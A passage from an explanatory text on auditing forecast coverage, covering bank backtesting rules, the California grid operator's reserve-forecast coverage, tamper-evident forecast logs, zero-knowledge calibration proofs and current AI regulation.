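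The audit is workable because trading produces an outcome every day, every bank forecasts the same 99% level, and too many misses cost the bank money. The rules also block some easy ways to lower the count. A day counts as a miss if its loss or limit is unavailable, and the bank must explain every miss in writing. The bank must also calculate each day's result twice, once from its actual trading and once as if it had kept the previous evening's positions, and the larger of the two miss counts applies.

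Whether a loss counts as a miss also depends on how the outcome is defined. Suppose the limit is 10 million dollars, and a bank loses 10.5 million on its positions but earns 1 million in fees. If fees count, its net loss is 9.5 million and no miss is recorded. The rules therefore exclude fees and commissions from both calculations.

Supervisors also check each trading desk separately, which is a form of group coverage, but the standard is loose. A desk must switch to a standard capital formula if losses exceed its 99% limit more than 12 times in a year, or its 97.5% limit more than 30 times. A desk whose "99%" limit covers only 95% of outcomes has 12 or fewer misses about 52% of the time. Because the test counts only misses, four huge losses in one week leave a bank in the green zone. The Basel Committee allows banks to run further statistical tests but doesn't require them.

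### Reserves on the California grid

California's grid operator runs a real-time electricity market that covers 23 areas of western North America. It predicts an upper and a lower quantile of the error in its latest forecast of demand minus wind and solar output, then reserves enough flexible generation to cover both. Since February 2023 it has used a form of quantile regression for this. Before that, it took quantiles of past errors at the same hour of the day.

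The operator's own market monitoring department publishes the coverage of both methods. The table shows its 2025 figures, from the California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026).

| Use of the forecast | Target | Older method | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute market, upward reserve | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| 15-minute market, downward reserve | 97.5% | 97.6% | 96.7% |
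| 5-minute market, upward reserve | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| 5-minute market, downward reserve | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Hourly sufficiency test, range over 23 areas | 95% | 90% to 94% | 88% to 92% |

In the 15-minute market, errors exceeded the regression's limits 3.3% of the time, about a third more often than the 2.5% target. The regression also required less reserve, averaging 1,729 megawatts upward compared with 1,907 for the older method. Coverage was much worse in the sufficiency test, which requires each area to show before every hour that it has enough flexible generation of its own. Misses in that test were 1.6 to 2.4 times as frequent as the target allows.

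The monitor traced most of that shortfall to a mismatch in forecast horizons. The regression uses errors that develop over 45 to 55 minutes, but the sufficiency test relies on forecasts made between 47.5 and 102.5 minutes ahead. Narasimhan (2025), in *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q3 2025*, found much lower coverage at the end of each hour than at the beginning. The older method used the same short-horizon errors and also fell short, so returning to it would not solve the problem.

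Anyone with the forecasts and outcomes could have measured this coverage, but explaining it required more access. The vendor that developed the regression did not give the operator the regression's diagnostics. *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (Jeong, 2023) therefore relies on a copy that the monitor rebuilt from written specifications. Only 35% of the copy's coefficients differed significantly from zero, which suggests that the regression's inputs had little predictive value. Without the operator's caps on its results, the regression had produced limits of hundreds of thousands of megawatts, although real errors rarely exceed a few thousand. With the caps, coverage was about 96%, so the coverage figure alone did not reveal this fault.

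Jeong also found that the operator had chosen the model using faulty data, which subtracted the forecast for the wrong interval. Before the launch, Zhou (2022), in *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)*, had presented the operator's case that the new method offered similar coverage with smaller reserves. A test on faulty data could not have established this in advance, but live data from 2023 roughly supported it. In the 15-minute market, upward coverage was about one percentage point lower than with the older method, and the upward reserve was 9% smaller.

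The review recommended a separate model for each use of the forecasts, and asked the operator to consider returning to the older method in the meantime. In 2025 the operator was still using the regression, and the horizons still did not match. The monitor can publish and recommend, but no capital multiplier rises when coverage falls short. The operator also varies the coverage target for its day-ahead reserve. In 2025 it aimed to cover 97.5% of outcomes on 4% of days, 75% on 11% of days and 50% on 33% of days, and added nothing on the remaining 52%. An auditor would have to separate the days by target, because a single coverage figure for that year would mean little.

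### What an auditor needs

The betting test of Antonov and colleagues uses only the issued forecasts and the outcomes, so an auditor can measure coverage without seeing a model's code, weights or training data. The auditor does need:

- the forecasts that users received, recorded before the outcomes occurred
- the outcomes, with every missing one marked as missing
- the features and group labels of each case, as they stood when the provider issued the forecast
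- evidence that the forecasts came from the deployed model

Group labels need a date because membership changes, as when a new product becomes an established one. California's operator sets a shared reserve for all the areas that pass the sufficiency test, and that group can change within the hour. According to Narasimhan, in 21% of the first quarter-hours in July 2025 the operator fitted its model to one group of areas and then applied it to a different one. The provider may never have collected some labels, such as race or health status, in which case the auditor can't measure coverage for those groups.

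An auditor who uses a log of live forecasts tests the deployed model. If the auditor instead tests a copy on separate data, the provider could submit a better-calibrated version than the one it sells, or replace the deployed model a week later. Each log entry should therefore state the model version and any adjustments made to the model's output, such as California's caps.

The auditor also has to check that the log is complete. Suppose a nominal 90% limit covers only 85% of 1,000 outcomes, leaving 150 misses. If the provider deletes 56 of them, 94 misses remain among 944 forecasts, and coverage appears to be 90%. The auditor can detect the deletions by comparing the log with copies kept by users. A random sample of 52 copies has a 95% chance of including at least one forecast missing from the log. If the auditor samples only forecasts that missed, seven copies are enough.

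### Flattering figures from honest data

A provider can make its coverage look better without falsifying anything by publishing only its best quarter. Suppose a prediction limit has 85% coverage and is checked against 60 independent outcomes each quarter. Even if the limit never improves, there is an 80% chance that at least one of eight quarters will show coverage of 90% or more.

A provider can also make coverage look better by choosing which cases to include. Leaving out product launches and holiday weeks removes many of the hardest forecasts, and merging new products with established ones hides the coverage shortfall among the new ones. A provider that reports on patients "over 75" may have tried cutoffs of 70 and 80 first. If a model predicts 21 quantile levels, the provider can also choose which of the 21 coverage figures to report.

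Pre-registration removes these choices. Before the test period begins, the provider or auditor publishes the test dates, the cases and groups to be included, the quantile levels, the treatment of missing outcomes, and the statistical test with its tolerance. Zhong and colleagues did part of this when they named most of their high-risk Alzheimer's groups in advance. California's operator also named its measures early. Zhou (2020) listed four, with coverage first, almost three years before the launch. This prevented a later change of measures, but it could not protect the comparison from faulty test data.

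Pre-registration also can't stop a provider from editing its forecasts once it knows the outcomes, but a time-stamped log can. Each day the provider sends the auditor a hash of its forecasts, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit. The forecasts can stay confidential until the outcomes arrive, when the provider hands them over and the auditor recomputes the hash to check that it matches.

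A matching hash proves that a file existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but it doesn't prove that users received the forecasts in it. A provider could deposit five sets of forecasts every day and later reveal only the set that happened to have the best coverage. The audit rules should therefore allow only one forecast per case, and the auditor should compare a sample of the deposited forecasts with users' copies.

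### Proving calibration while the model stays secret

Sometimes an auditor wants to test a model on chosen cases before anyone relies on it, but the provider refuses to reveal the model. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for this kind of problem. It lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, use such proofs to check a classifier's calibration:

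1. The provider commits to a hidden model, so that it can't switch models during the test.
2. The auditor supplies a reference dataset with known answers.
3. The provider runs the model on every case and proves that the stated confidence came from the hidden model.
4. The provider proves whether the calibration error over all the cases is below a public threshold.

The calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence. The auditor learns whether the model passed, but nothing about its parameters or training data.

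Rabanser and colleagues designed the method to catch a provider that feigns uncertainty about some people to delay or deny them a service. A provider whose system reports ranges could do the same by giving one group needlessly wide ranges, so an audit should test for overcoverage as well as undercoverage.

The proof applies only to the reference dataset, which must include enough of the people who might be affected. Even then, a single average can hide errors in a small group, as it can for coverage. The method also tests classifier confidence, but extending it to quantile coverage looks simple in principle, because the provider would only have to prove where each quantile came from and count the outcomes at or below it.

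The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The provider must prove a complete run of the model for every reference case, so the computation grows with model size and the number of cases. The earlier test of a claimed 90% against a true 88% would need about 1,470 such proofs. A proof that the provider trained the model honestly would give further assurance, but Rabanser and colleagues consider existing methods infeasible for all but simple models. For a system that issues forecasts every day, a log with deposited hashes takes much less computation and lets an auditor test the forecasts that people actually used.

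### What current rules require

Banks are unusual in being legally required to count misses. In the United States, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required banks subject to its market-risk rules to count, once a quarter, how many of the previous 250 days had a trading loss above the limit. General rules for AI address accuracy instead.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people. These systems must also keep automatic logs, which could supply part of an auditor's record. But the Act doesn't require providers to report coverage, so a provider could declare the average size of its forecast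 errors without disclosing how often outcomes fall within its predicted ranges.

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Technical standards and US guidance leave the same gap. The 2022 specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure classifier performance but doesn't address quantile forecasts. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients, with confidence intervals. Those intervals describe the device's average performance and don't test the ranges it gives for individual patients. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests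 breaking accuracy down by data segment, but it is voluntary.

None of these documents requires a provider to show that its 90% ranges contain 90% of outcomes. A buyer who needs that evidence has to ask for it in the contract.

### The contents of a coverage statement

A coverage statement can be checked if someone else could recompute it from the record. The table lists what such a statement must contain, with the earlier warehouse of 900 established and 100 new products as an example. The example uses one forecast per product, each from a randomly chosen day, so that a single unusual day cannot dominate the result. The confidence intervals treat the outcomes as independent.

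| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity, horizon and level | Next-day demand for each product, 90% prediction interval |
| Model | Version number, with all caps and recalibration applied |
| Period | January to March 2026, fixed in December 2025 |
| Cases | All 1,000 products, one random day each, no exclusions |
| Missing outcomes | None; the rules would have counted them as misses |
| Overall coverage | 90% (95% confidence interval 88% to 92%) |
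| Misses in each tail | 3% below the interval, 7% above |
| Coverage in groups named in advance | Established products 92% (90% to 94%); new products 72% (63% to 80%) |
| Sharpness | Average width of 35 units |
| Test and tolerance | Coverage of at least 88% overall and 85% in each group, with the significance level |
| Features tested | Product age; the auditor had no promotion calendar |
| Record | Daily hashes held by the auditor, and a sample matched to users' copies |
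| Auditor | Name, who paid, and what access the auditor had |
| Consequence of failure | The provider must recalibrate and repeat the test within three months |
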